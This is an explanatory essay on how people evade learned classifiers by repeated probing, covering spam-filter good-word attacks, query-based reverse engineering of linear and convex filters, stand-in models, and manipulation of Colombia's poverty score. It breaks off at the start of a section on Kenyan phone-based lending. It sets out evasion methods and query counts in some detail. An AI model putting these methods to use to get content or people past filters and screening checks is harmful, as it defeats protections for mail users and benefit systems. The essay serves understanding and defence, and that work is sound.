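# How people game learned classifiers by cheap, repeated probing

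## What a classifier's answers reveal

A learned classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class, such as spam or not spam, using a rule learned from past examples. Such classifiers have filtered email since the early 2000s, and organisations now also use them to sort essays, job applications, insurance claims and files. With many of them, anyone can submit an input, see what happens to it, change something and submit it again. Probing means doing this to learn what the classifier rewards or flags.

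Nearly all machine learning assumes that future inputs will resemble the training examples. People who want to get past a classifier deliberately break that assumption. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, argue that a classifier's accuracy then means little, because it was measured without anyone trying to evade the classifier.

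### A filter with a threshold

A mail filter, for example, computes features of each message, which are measurable properties such as the words it contains or the share of its text in capitals. A learned rule turns these features into a single number, the score, and the filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a fixed value, the threshold. Google's developer lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* describes a filter whose scores range from 0 to 1 and represent the probability that a message is spam. One message scores 0.99 and another 0.51. The filter blocks both with a threshold of 0.5, but only the first with a threshold of 0.95.

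Every possible message can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each feature. The decision boundary is the surface that separates the points the filter blocks from those it lets through. Rewording a message moves its point, so the sender of a blocked message looks for a rewording that moves the point across the boundary but keeps the message's purpose intact.

A false positive is an innocent message that a filter blocks, and a false negative is a spam message that it misses. Raising the threshold for blocking produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, so the right setting depends on how bad each error is. In 2000, *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* treated blocking a good message as λ times as harmful as letting a spam message pass. If q is the probability that a message is spam, the expected harm is q for passing it and λ(1 − q) for blocking it, so blocking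 is less harmful only when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ). A λ of 9, which allows for the work of recovering and resending a lost message, gives a threshold of 0.9, and a λ of 999 gives 0.999.

Real filters are set with the same caution. Apache SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, adds up points for each suspicious property of a message. Its manual, *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf*, gives a default threshold of 5.0 points, calls that "quite aggressive", and recommends 8.0 or 10.0 to internet providers. Raising the threshold to avoid false positives also widens the range of scores at which an unwanted message gets through.

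### Queries and the feedback they bring

A query is one input whose answer the submitter can see or infer. A spammer makes a query by emailing his own test account and checking which folder the message lands in. Other examples are a student running an essay through a text detector's free trial, a claimant resubmitting a claim with a different description, and an applicant reapplying with a reworded résumé. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), lists query access among an attacker's basic capabilities. It calls attacks that need little or no other knowledge the most practical, because they use interfaces that exist for normal use. These attacks are also hard to spot, because a probe arrives by the same route as a customer's message and may look just like one.

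Without feedback from a classifier, an attacker can only guess what will get past it. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) describes a distinction from 2006 between passive attacks on spam filters, in which the spammer makes educated guesses about which harmless words to add, and active attacks, in which he uses feedback to find a list of words that works.

Classifiers differ in how much their feedback reveals. Label-only feedback gives just the class, such as whether a message was delivered. A score also shows how far the input is from the threshold, if the submitter knows the threshold. An explanation names the features that counted. A sample header in the configuration files of Apache SpamAssassin contains all three: the verdict "Yes", a score of 14.0 against a required 5.0, and the names of the tests the message triggered, including HOME_EMPLOYMENT and LINES_OF_YELLING.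 Anyone who reads it can tell that the message is nine points over the limit and which content to start cutting. The filter attaches this header for the recipient, so a spammer sees it only if he controls a mailbox behind the filter or runs the program himself.

Most small changes to a message do not change the classifier's decision, so it matters how much detail the classifier returns. If it returns a score, the sender can see the effect of deleting one word even when the message stays blocked. If it returns only a label, the sender cannot tell a helpful change from a useless one until some combination of changes alters the label.

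People also use the answers differently. An applicant whose résumé fails a screen for lack of a skill can learn the skill. This is improvement, a change that gets a better answer and raises the quality the employer wants the screen to measure. The applicant can also list the skill without learning it. This is gaming, a change that gets a better answer without changing that quality. The classifier receives only features, which may be identical for the two résumés. Gaming in this sense is not always harmful. For example, a charity whose newsletter is repeatedly mistaken for spam might reword its subject lines until the filter accepts it. The rewording leaves the newsletter's quality unchanged but corrects a false positive.

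### Ten answers to find a threshold

Label-only feedback can be enough to locate a filter's threshold precisely. Suppose a sender can work out his messages' scores, from 0 to 1, but doesn't know that the provider has set the threshold at 0.62. He sends a message that scores 0.5, and it arrives, so the threshold is between 0.5 and 1. The filter blocks his next message, at 0.75, which narrows the range to 0.5 to 0.75. It also blocks one at 0.625, which narrows it to 0.5 to 0.625. Each answer halves the range, so after n answers its width is 1/2ⁿ. Ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth, whereas working up the scale a thousandth at a time could take a thousand queries. Twenty answers narrow it to about a millionth.

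This procedure, binary search, works here because the threshold is fixed, the same input always gets the same answer, and the sender can choose the score. The last condition is the least realistic, since senders control words, not scores. But someone with one message that passes and another that fails can do something similar by repeatedly halving the differences between them until the two differ only slightly.

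In computer security, this general pattern is called an oracle attack. An oracle is any part of a system that gives a yes-or-no answer to whatever an outsider submits, and the attacker uses those answers to guide a systematic search. In the standard example, from cryptography, the oracle is a server that decrypts messages. Many encryption schemes pad messages to a fixed length, and some servers used to report whether a decrypted message had valid padding. In 1998 and again in 2002, cryptographers showed that an attacker could send altered copies of an intercepted message, note which ones the server reported as invalid, and recover the text without learning the key. In the 2002 version, the attacker could work out one byte at a time, with at most 256 tries for each. A 16-byte block therefore takes at most about 4,000 tries, while guessing the whole block at once would take up to 2¹²⁸.

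Even a weak statistical link between an oracle's answers and the truth is often enough if a machine can repeat the search. A classifier that blocks or passes messages is also an oracle, and its answers are harder to hide. Engineers could remove the padding report from the servers, but a mail filter has to either deliver a message or not, and that result reveals the classifier's decision.

A real message has thousands of features, while the threshold example has one, but having more features does not necessarily protect a filter from probing. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues proved this for one broad family of classifiers in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), extending a theory that Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek had begun in 2005. In this family, one of the two classes fills a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays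 inside it. The number of queries needed to find an evasion that changes the message nearly as little as possible then grows only polynomially, so doubling the number of features multiplies the queries by a roughly fixed factor rather than squaring them. The evader needs only one good crossing point on the decision boundary and never has to reconstruct the rest.

### A hundred variants at two percent each

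Some people do not search at all and simply try many versions. Suppose a filter catches 98% of messages of a certain kind, so that a single variant passes with probability p = 2%. If the variants pass or fail independently, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each variant independently has a 2% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one of a hundred passes is about 87%. Thirty-five variants are enough for better than even odds. With a filter ten times as strict, which passes each variant 0.2% of the time, the chance for a hundred variants falls to 18%, but for a thousand it is about 86%. A stricter filter therefore takes more tries to pass, and whether that stops anyone depends on how much time or money each try takes.

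The independence assumption is generous to the attacker, because variants of one message share a sender, a purpose and usually a structure, and they fail together if the filter reacts to something they share. Suppose one message in ten lies near the boundary, so that each of its variants passes with probability 20%, and the other nine never pass in any wording. The average pass rate is still 2%, but a randomly chosen message now has only about a 10% chance of getting at least one of a hundred variants through. The formula overstates the chance of success whenever variants share a pass rate that differs from message to message.

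Language models can produce many variants quickly, but there is some evidence that they repeat themselves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means the same. The average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of these sets of 50. Switching models added only limited variety, since the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

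The size of the effect is disputed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same prompt will score as similar on this measure even when their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data did so two to three times as often, so the objection doesn't explain all of the repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably raises diversity, which would give a prober some control over the correlation. Neither paper tested the texts on a classifier, and texts with similar meanings can still fall on opposite sides of a boundary. The true figure for a hundred machine-written variants is probably below 87%, but these measurements don't show how far below.

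A person who notices which variants pass the classifier can model the next batch on them, and the pass rate then rises as probing continues.

### What a try costs

A try is worth making when the chance of passing, times the value of a pass, exceeds the cost of the try. If the chance is 2% and a pass is worth $10, a try is worth making only if it costs less than 20 cents, including the costs of making the variant, submitting it, and the risk of being caught.

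Generative tools have cut the first of these to almost nothing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a study of fraudulent emails tailored to their targets, puts the price of generating one message at $0.002 to $0.004, so a hundred cost 20 to 40 cents. A person who takes five minutes per rewrite and values their time at $12 an hour spends a dollar's worth of time on each, five times what the example allows.

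Making a variant includes checking that it still works. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017), which deals with malicious files, counts three operations separately: altering the file, testing that the altered file still works, and querying the detector. Each test took about 45 seconds. An illustrative cost function in the paper gives a detector query a weight of 1, a test 0.5 and an alteration 0.01. Making variants of files was thus already the easy part in 2017, because a program could alter them mechanically. Language models have now made variants of prose similarly easy to produce.

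Submitting a query still requires the same accounts, fees, phone numbers and waiting times as before, and an employer who accepts one application per person per year makes a second query very difficult. The penalties for being caught are also largely unchanged. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) stress in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that a flagged query, one that the classifier puts in the unwanted class, is worse for the person probing than one that passes, because it can trigger throttling or suspension of the account. For a student, it can mean a misconduct hearing. Generative tools do help a sender who has found a message that passes and wants to use it many times. Sethi and Kantardzic note that a blacklist easily stops exact copies, but the tools can quickly reword the message to get round this, to the extent that the rewordings really differ.

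In practice, many people seem to use low-effort methods to evade classifiers. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that someone had altered to evade it. The alterations were simple, such as cropping, masking or blurring an image, and showed no sign of the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. But the sample excludes pages that the detector confidently passed, which may include more skilful alterations.

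### Probing a stand-in

Querying the real classifier takes resources and risks getting caught, and some classifiers are closed to outside queries. A person may therefore probe a similar model instead, called a stand-in classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic simulated an attacker who spends a limited number of real queries, trains a model on the answers, and then probes that model "at theoretically zero cost". The copy only has to be right about where some of the passing region lies.

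Other stand-ins require no queries to the target. NIST mentions attackers who train several models of their own and look for inputs that fool them. A spammer can also install SpamAssassin and read the full header for every draft, although the target mail server may have a different threshold, different points for each test, and word statistics learned from other people's mail.

All of this depends on transfer, meaning that an input tuned against one classifier also gets the wanted answer from another. Transfer happens often enough to be useful because models trained for the same task tend to have partly overlapping boundaries. According to NIST, its success depends on the target's vulnerability and the stand-in's complexity. Researchers demonstrated transfer against a commercial product by training a shadow model of Proofpoint's email protection system and using what they learned from it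 to evade the real system. The demonstration led to no known attack. When transfer fails, the prober finds out only by submitting the input to the real classifier, where the failure counts as a flagged query.

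## Spam filters and the first theory of probing, 2002 to 2006

Much of the theory of probing began with a simple kind of spam filter that judges a message word by word. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham argued that filters should look at content, because spammers can get around any other barrier but still have to deliver their message. His filter combined the spam probabilities of individual words, and he reported that it missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000. In *So Far, So Good* (2003), he still put his filtering rate above 99.7%, although spammers had begun to write messages designed to get past such filters. He thought they could do this only by using fewer incriminating words or adding more innocent ones.

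### How the words add up

The most popular filter of this kind was naive Bayes. It counts how often each word appears in past spam and in past legitimate mail, and treats each word in a new message as a separate piece of evidence. It is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently within each class.

Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the odds that a new message is spam start at 1 to 1. The message contains two words that are each 20 times as common in spam, which raises the odds to 20 × 20, or 400 to 1. The filter blocks anything above 9 to 1, a spam probability of 0.9. The sender now adds two words that are each ten times as common in legitimate mail. The odds fall to 400/(10 × 10), or 4 to 1, and the filter delivers the message even though it still contains both of the original words.

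In practice filters take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum:

log odds of spam = log [P(spam)/P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam)/P(word | legitimate)]

Each term after the first is the weight of one word. Words that are more common in spam have positive weights, and words that are more common in legitimate mail have negative ones. A maximum entropy (maxent) filter, which statisticians call logistic regression, also adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes calculates each weight separately from that word's counts, while maxent training adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible. Both are linear classifiers, which means that their decision boundaries are flat.

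A filter that adds up word weights counts innocent words the same whether they appear in the sales pitch or in an unrelated paragraph at the bottom. Graham nevertheless doubted in December 2002 that spammers could exploit this. The words with the most negative weights are the names of a person's friends and the terms they use at work, which differ for each recipient, and he thought spammers had no way to find them out.

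### Ten thousand messages to one mailbox

John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile mail filter project, showed at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004 that a spammer with feedback could find such words. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes the two attacks on POPFile that he presented there. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message without using feedback, and the filter delivered 0.04% of the altered messages.

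In the second attack, Graham-Cumming again added random words to each message, but he also included a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when a mail program loads it. A notification meant that the message had arrived. He trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in the messages known to have arrived, to learn which words the first filter favoured. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message through. The web bug's feedback was label-only and incomplete, since a delivered message that nobody opened looked the same to the sender as a blocked one.

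Graham-Cumming called the attack successful but impractical. Ten thousand queries are a lot for one mailbox, and the attacker gets no feedback if the mail program doesn't load remote images. On a Python mailing list, a critic suggested that he could have skipped the 10,000 messages and taken words from the target's public web pages and posts. Graham-Cumming replied in *spam classification breaker* (2004) that he had tested this too. It was less effective than probing, but about 40% of the uncommon words he found near his own email address online were "pure ham" (filter writers call legitimate mail "ham"). Graham was right that the best words differ between recipients, but many recipients publish theirs online.

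### Good words

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek then measured how many added words a spammer needs, and how many queries it takes to find them. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), they trained a naive Bayes filter and a maxent filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. They set both thresholds so that the filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. They then calculated how many added words would get the median blocked spam message, and therefore half of all blocked spam, past each filter.

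Adding random dictionary words to spam made it more likely to be caught, because spammers had already used them so much that the average dictionary word counted as a sign of spam. Common English words did work, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the words. Words that are frequent in ordinary text and rare in spam worked much better. With the best sources, 112 of them were enough to get past naive Bayes and 149 to get past maxent, without any queries. Reuters news articles were the best source for naive Bayes but the worst for maxent, which took 735 words, so a spammer who guesses wrong about the type of filter has to send longer messages.

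A spammer who can query the filter can test words individually. In Lowd and Meek's method, the spammer first finds two messages that differ by one word, where the filter blocks one and delivers the other. The blocked message must be close to the threshold, so adding a single good word is usually enough to get it delivered. Each query can therefore test one dictionary word. A quick version of the search stops when it has found enough good words. A longer version also compares them with spammy words of different strengths and keeps the best.

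| Search method | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: queries | Maxent: words needed | Maxent: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maxent filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, with 31% fewer false negatives at the same false positive rate. But it was much easier to game once the spammer could query it, because individual features carried more weight. Its most innocent feature carried 63% of the weight needed to get the median blocked message through, compared with 13% in naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maxent filter to keep its weights smaller, the attacks required 60% to 100% more words. The filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes, and they expected shrinking the weights further to make it less accurate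 on ordinary mail.

These lists work on every account behind a shared filter, whereas Graham-Cumming had found his words for one person's filter. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages through. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 queries may be too many. They also tested adding up to 100 words to each spam message from a list of 1,000 good words found by the quick search. The amount of spam blocked fell by 63% for naive Bayes and by 99.8% for maxent, though retraining the filters on such messages undid nearly all of the damage.

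### Full knowledge or only queries

A good-word list gets messages through, but it doesn't tell the spammer whether a smaller change would have been enough. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, had already worked out the smallest sufficient change for an attacker who knows everything about the filter. They treat spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs and gains. The adversary knows every weight, the threshold, and the cost of every possible change to a message. If the message scores above the threshold by some gap, the adversary solves this problem:

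minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: total reduction in score ≥ gap

Suppose a message is 5 points over the threshold. Removing the product's name would lower the score by 5 but make the advertisement much less effective, reducing the adversary's gain by 10. Adding either of two innocent words would lower the score by 3 and the gain by 1. The adversary adds both words, provided that delivery is worth more than the 2 lost. With thousands of possible changes, this becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the best combination of items within a limit. The problem is hard in general, but Dalvi and colleagues show that rounding the scores to small steps makes it possible to compute a solution to any desired precision.

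Dalvi and colleagues then adjust the classifier to the altered messages they expect. In their spam experiments, a filter built this way could greatly outperform a standard one. They acknowledge that neither side is likely to know all the other's parameters in practice, but think each could make a rough guess.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, object that the assumption of perfect knowledge is unrealistic, and replace it with queries. Their attacker can submit any combination of features and see whether the filter blocks it. The attacker also has one message that the filter blocks, one that it delivers, and a cost function a(x). The cost is zero for the ideal message, which for a spammer is the one with the best sales pitch, and increases as a message departs from it. The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the cost of the cheapest message that gets through:

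MAC = min a(x), over all messages x that the filter delivers

The attacker must find a delivered message whose cost is at most k times the MAC. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and with the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages. Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers and costs ACRE k-learnable if some method always achieves this, where ACRE stands for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering". The limit on queries rules out trying every message, since fifty words that can each be present or absent already give 2⁵⁰ possible messages, about a thousand trillion.

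Some classifiers don't allow such a method. A filter might deliver only two of all possible messages, one that the attacker already knows and another that would serve the attacker much better. Every wrong guess returns the same answer, "blocked", so the attacker can find the better message only by luck or exhaustive search. Such a filter would be useless for ordinary mail. The filters people actually used were linear, and a prober can exploit that regularity.

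### Features on a continuous scale

Suppose first that every feature is a number the sender can change freely. A linear filter with weights w and threshold T blocks a message when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T

The attacker doesn't know the filter's weights or threshold. Lowd and Meek's method starts with a message the filter blocks and changes its features one at a time until it matches a message the filter delivers. The filter's answer must flip at some point, and finding that point takes at most one query per feature. The feature whose change flipped the answer must have a nonzero weight, and the method measures the other features' weights relative to it.

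The attacker uses binary search on this reference feature to bring the message almost exactly to the threshold, on the delivered side. The attacker then moves the feature one unit further in the safe direction, so the gap between the message's score and the threshold equals the reference feature's weight. Next, the attacker changes a second feature until the filter blocks the message. If this takes four units, the second feature has a quarter of the reference feature's weight. Repeating this line search for each feature gives all the relative weights. Each search needs few queries because the attacker increases the step exponentially until the filter's decision flips, then narrows the range by halving. A feature that doesn't flip the decision even after a very large change counts as having no weight.

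Once the attacker knows the weights, changing a single feature is enough. The attacker picks the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost and changes it as far as necessary. Lowd and Meek prove that, for any ε above zero, this finds a delivered message whose cost is at most (1 + ε) times the minimum, using polynomially many queries. The proof assumes that the attacker can change one feature as far as needed at a constant cost per unit. That is seldom possible with an email, where most features are words that are either present or absent.

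### Words that are present or absent

Boolean features, which take only two values, make the filter's weights much harder to learn, because the attacker can no longer bring a message right up to the threshold by adjusting one feature. To show that a word matters at all, the attacker needs two messages that differ only in that word and that the filter classifies differently. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether such a pair exists is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

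It is hard to work out whether a word can ever change a filter's decision, even for someone who can read the weights. Suppose three words have weights of 3, 5 and 9, a fourth has a weight of 0.5, and the filter blocks any message that scores more than 12. The fourth word can change the decision only if the other words in the message add up to exactly 12, as the words with weights 3 and 9 do. If the threshold were 11, no combination of the other three would add up to it, so the fourth word would never make any difference. This is easy to check with three words, but every further word doubles the number of combinations.

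Lowd and Meek give a second method that doesn't require the spammer to know which words matter. The spammer starts from a message the filter delivers and treats it as the ideal spam message with many changes. The spammer then tries undoing each change, or replacing two changes with a single different one, and keeps the result whenever the filter still delivers the message. Each successful step leaves one fewer change, and the search ends when no such step works.

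They prove that the final message has at most twice as many changes as the fewest needed to get it delivered. If some delivered version had fewer than half as many changes as the final message, its changes would have to lower the score by more on average, and at least one of them would lower it by more than the two weakest changes in the final message combined. The search could then have replaced those two changes with that one, so it would not have stopped.

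The guarantee holds only if every change is equally undesirable to the attacker, so that removing the product's name is no worse than removing "the". Even with this restriction, the result gave defenders less reason to rely on secrecy. Dalvi and colleagues had assumed that the attacker knew the complete filter. In the Boolean case, attackers can get within a factor of two of the best possible result even if they can't work out which words affect the filter's decision.

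### A thousand runs on each filter

Lowd and Meek tested the second method on filters trained on the same 500,000 Hotmail messages, with about 290,000 features. An outsider could not guess most of these features, so the researchers limited the attacker to lists of English words. One list had 23,000 dictionary words, another had the 1,000 most common words in the training mail, and a third had 1,000 random words. For each combination of filter and list, they ran the search 1,000 times, starting each run from one legitimate email and one spam email. They also made the search more efficient by recording which changes had already failed.

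| Filter | Word list | Median number of changes | Median cost relative to the cheapest | Median queries | Most queries in a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Maxent | 23,000 dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maxent | 1,000 common | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
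| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maxent | 1,000 random | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The median number of changes was within 17% of the optimum in every setting, and the worst result was 50% above it, where the theorem allows 100%. The shorter lists needed about a tenth as many queries and added only a few changes to the median message. Random words did about as well as common ones because the search keeps only those that help, whereas the spammer in the good-word experiment without feedback had to add random words indiscriminately.

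These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against maxent in which the search found no word that flipped the classification. The attacker could change only the body of the email, and sometimes the other features determined the classification. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer could usually get around this by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages, but they didn't test it.

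The researchers also simulated the queries on their own filters. At one message per second, 9,000 queries would take two and a half hours and 261,000 would take three days, and the filter would flag many of them as they arrived at the same test account. These queries get a single message through, whereas about 60,000 to 70,000 queries in the good-word experiment produced a list of words that works for many messages. Lowd and Meek say that they designed the algorithms to be easy to analyse and that a spammer with some knowledge of email could manage with far fewer queries.

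### Noise, retraining and curved boundaries

Both of Lowd and Meek's methods assume that the filter always gives the same answer to the same message. Lowd and Meek left open what happens when the answers are noisy, when the attacker doesn't know the features, or when the filter is often retrained. They argued that occasional random wrong answers would defeat their algorithms as written, but that a patient attacker could get around this by repeating each query and averaging the results. The wrong answers would also let some spam through and block some legitimate mail. Retraining seemed more promising to them, because the good words that spammers overuse would stop marking a message as legitimate.

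An attacker can also try to exploit retraining if the filter learns automatically from its own decisions. Graham-Cumming tested this in 2006 by flooding such a filter with spam messages that each contained one made-up word. Thousands of new spam words diluted the weight of the genuine ones, and the share of real spam that the filter caught fell from 99.8% to about 97%. But the attack needed about 340,000 extra messages to get 101 real spam messages delivered, and it would not affect a filter that regularly deletes rare words from its records.

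In 2010, Nelson and colleagues extended the theory from linear filters to all filters whose blocked or allowed region is convex, such as detectors that draw a sphere around normal behaviour and flag everything outside it. The search is simplest when the blocked region is convex and the total change to a message is the sum of the changes to its features. The attacker picks a limit on the total change and applies all of it to one feature at a time, once upwards and once downwards, which takes 2D queries for D features. If one of these messages gets through, the limit is high enough. If the filter blocks them all, it must also block every other message within the limit, because each of those lies between blocked ones. A binary search then finds the lowest limit that works. A refined version needs fewer queries on linear filters than Lowd and Meek's method, because it never estimates the weights.

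When the delivered region is the convex one, the number of queries grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of features, so doubling the features multiplies the queries by about 32. This growth is polynomial, but an attack may still need far too many queries to be practical. The number of queries also depends on how changes to a message are measured. If the blocked region is convex and the change is measured as the straight-line distance between two messages instead of the sum of the changes to each feature, Nelson and colleagues prove that the number of queries can grow exponentially. By their formula, finding a message that gets through with at most twice the smallest possible change takes at least 1.3 million queries in the worst case with 100 features, and more than 10⁶² with 1,000. This result gives spam filters little protection, because Nelson and colleagues consider the sum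 of the changes the natural measure for edits to an email. The guarantees for convex regions don't extend to neural networks, since generally neither side of a neural network's boundary is convex.

Nelson and colleagues also list several obstacles that their theory doesn't cover. A real attacker may see only some of the filter's answers, and has to turn each chosen combination of features back into an actual email, which is generally difficult. They leave open whether the search would work against a filter that adapts during the search. Their attacker also doesn't try to hide. The queries all start from the message the attacker wants to send, so anyone watching the filter can fairly easily infer the attacker's goal.

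## Secret or published rules for people who adapt, from 2011

A spam filter can treat anyone who tries to get past it as an opponent, but an office that awards benefits, loans or school places can't, because many of the people who adjust their applications deserve what they are asking for. The office also has to decide how much to tell them about its rule. If it publishes the rule, people know what to change without querying it; otherwise they have to probe or guess.

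### Forty-seven points in Colombia

In 1994, Colombia began scoring households for poverty in what it called the Census of the Poor. Interviewers went door to door asking about housing, utilities, education and family members, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (the poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality processed its own answers.

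Sometime after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the formula behind the score, in a presentation and a pamphlet. Camacho and Conover (2011) found in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* that a sharp break then emerged in the distribution of scores, exactly at the threshold of 47. From 1998 onwards, many more families scored at or just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over time.

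In a 2010 version of the paper, Camacho and Conover rule out several innocent explanations. The formula allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and these don't cluster at 47. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had nothing to gain from their answers, show no break either. Most recorded scores match the recorded answers, so whoever manipulated the scores had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the result. One municipality recorded about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. Nationwide, Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% were below the threshold, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey.

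They roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, in a country of about 40 million. They put the financial impact at about 7% of the health and social security budget.

The evidence points mainly to officials, although there were also stories of families hiding their possessions or borrowing children for the interview. The break was larger in municipalities with closely fought mayoral elections, where an extra vote mattered more to the politicians in charge. An official who can edit the answers can change them easily, but a family has to deceive an interviewer standing in its home, so the Colombian figures don't show how far ordinary applicants would go. For its second census, which began in 2003, the government wrote a new questionnaire and kept the formula secret. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study that still found manipulation by individuals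 in that census.

### The price of a place

To predict what applicants will do, an institution needs to know how much money or effort each change would take. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) made this the basis of their model in *Strategic Classification*. Strategic classification is the theory of learning a rule when the people judged can spend money or effort to change their features. In the paper's opening example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do better. If it selects pupils by the number of books at home, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

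In the model, the institution first publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects each set of features. A person with features x then looks for the cheapest set of features y that the rule accepts, and changes to it if

gain from acceptance > c(x, y)

where c(x, y) is the cost of getting from x to y. Otherwise the person changes nothing. The institution wants its decisions to match what people's original features deserved, so it chooses the rule that is most accurate after everyone has responded. Unlike a spammer and a filter, the two sides can both come out ahead, for instance when a good school admits a good student.

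Suppose a school wants to admit pupils who would score at least 60 on an entrance test without coaching. A place is worth a little over $2,000 to every family, and coaching in test tricks adds a point for $100 without teaching the pupil anything, so families will pay for up to 20 points. If the school publishes a threshold of 60, every pupil from 40 upwards gets in. To keep out those between 40 and 59, it has to raise the threshold to 80. A pupil at 60 will then buy the 20 points needed to get in, but a pupil at 59 would need 21, which cost more than the place is worth.

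With the higher threshold, the school admits exactly the pupils it wants, but only if those who score between 60 and 79 game the test. With ten pupils at each score, these 200 pupils spend an average of $1,050 each on coaching, or $210,000 in total, to get places the school wanted to give them anyway. A pupil at 75 who refuses coaching, or whose parents have never heard of it, is rejected even though a pupil at 60 who buys it gets in.

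In practice, adapting costs some people more than others. Suppose three groups of applicants each have ten pupils at every score. The first pays $100 for each point gained through coaching, the second pays $200 because the coaching centre is far away, and the third never uses coaching.

| Published threshold | Lowest ability admitted, $100 a point | Lowest ability admitted, $200 a point | Lowest ability admitted, no coaching | Unqualified pupils admitted | Qualified pupils excluded |
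|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 300 | 0 |
| 70 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 0 | 300 |

A threshold of 70 produces the fewest mistakes, but no threshold is right for all three groups. When coaching cost everyone the same, the school could allow for it by adding 20 points to the threshold. Now the same test score may reflect ability in one pupil and coaching in another, and the school can't tell which. The qualified pupils it excludes are those who find gaming expensive or unacceptable.

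With many features, the institution also has to work out which changes people will choose. Hardt and colleagues prove that it can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule if costs are separable. The cost of a change is then a value for the end point minus a value for the starting point, or zero if that is negative. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 100 books minus the price of 50. Everyone who adapts can then aim for the same target, the lowest-cost set of features that the rule accepts. Whether a person can reach it at an acceptable cost depends only on the value of their starting point. Any published rule therefore works like a threshold on that one value, and the institution only has to find the best threshold. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard.

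They also tested their approach on data about spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of the revenue a spammer would lose by changing each feature. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when this estimate was quite inaccurate and there was little gaming.

### What it costs to change a phone habit

Many Kenyans borrow through apps that score them on how they use their phones, and some borrowers try to work out the scoring. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested published and secret rules in a field experiment that imitated these apps. A later version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), recounts a press report about a fraudster who spent several months studying a lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

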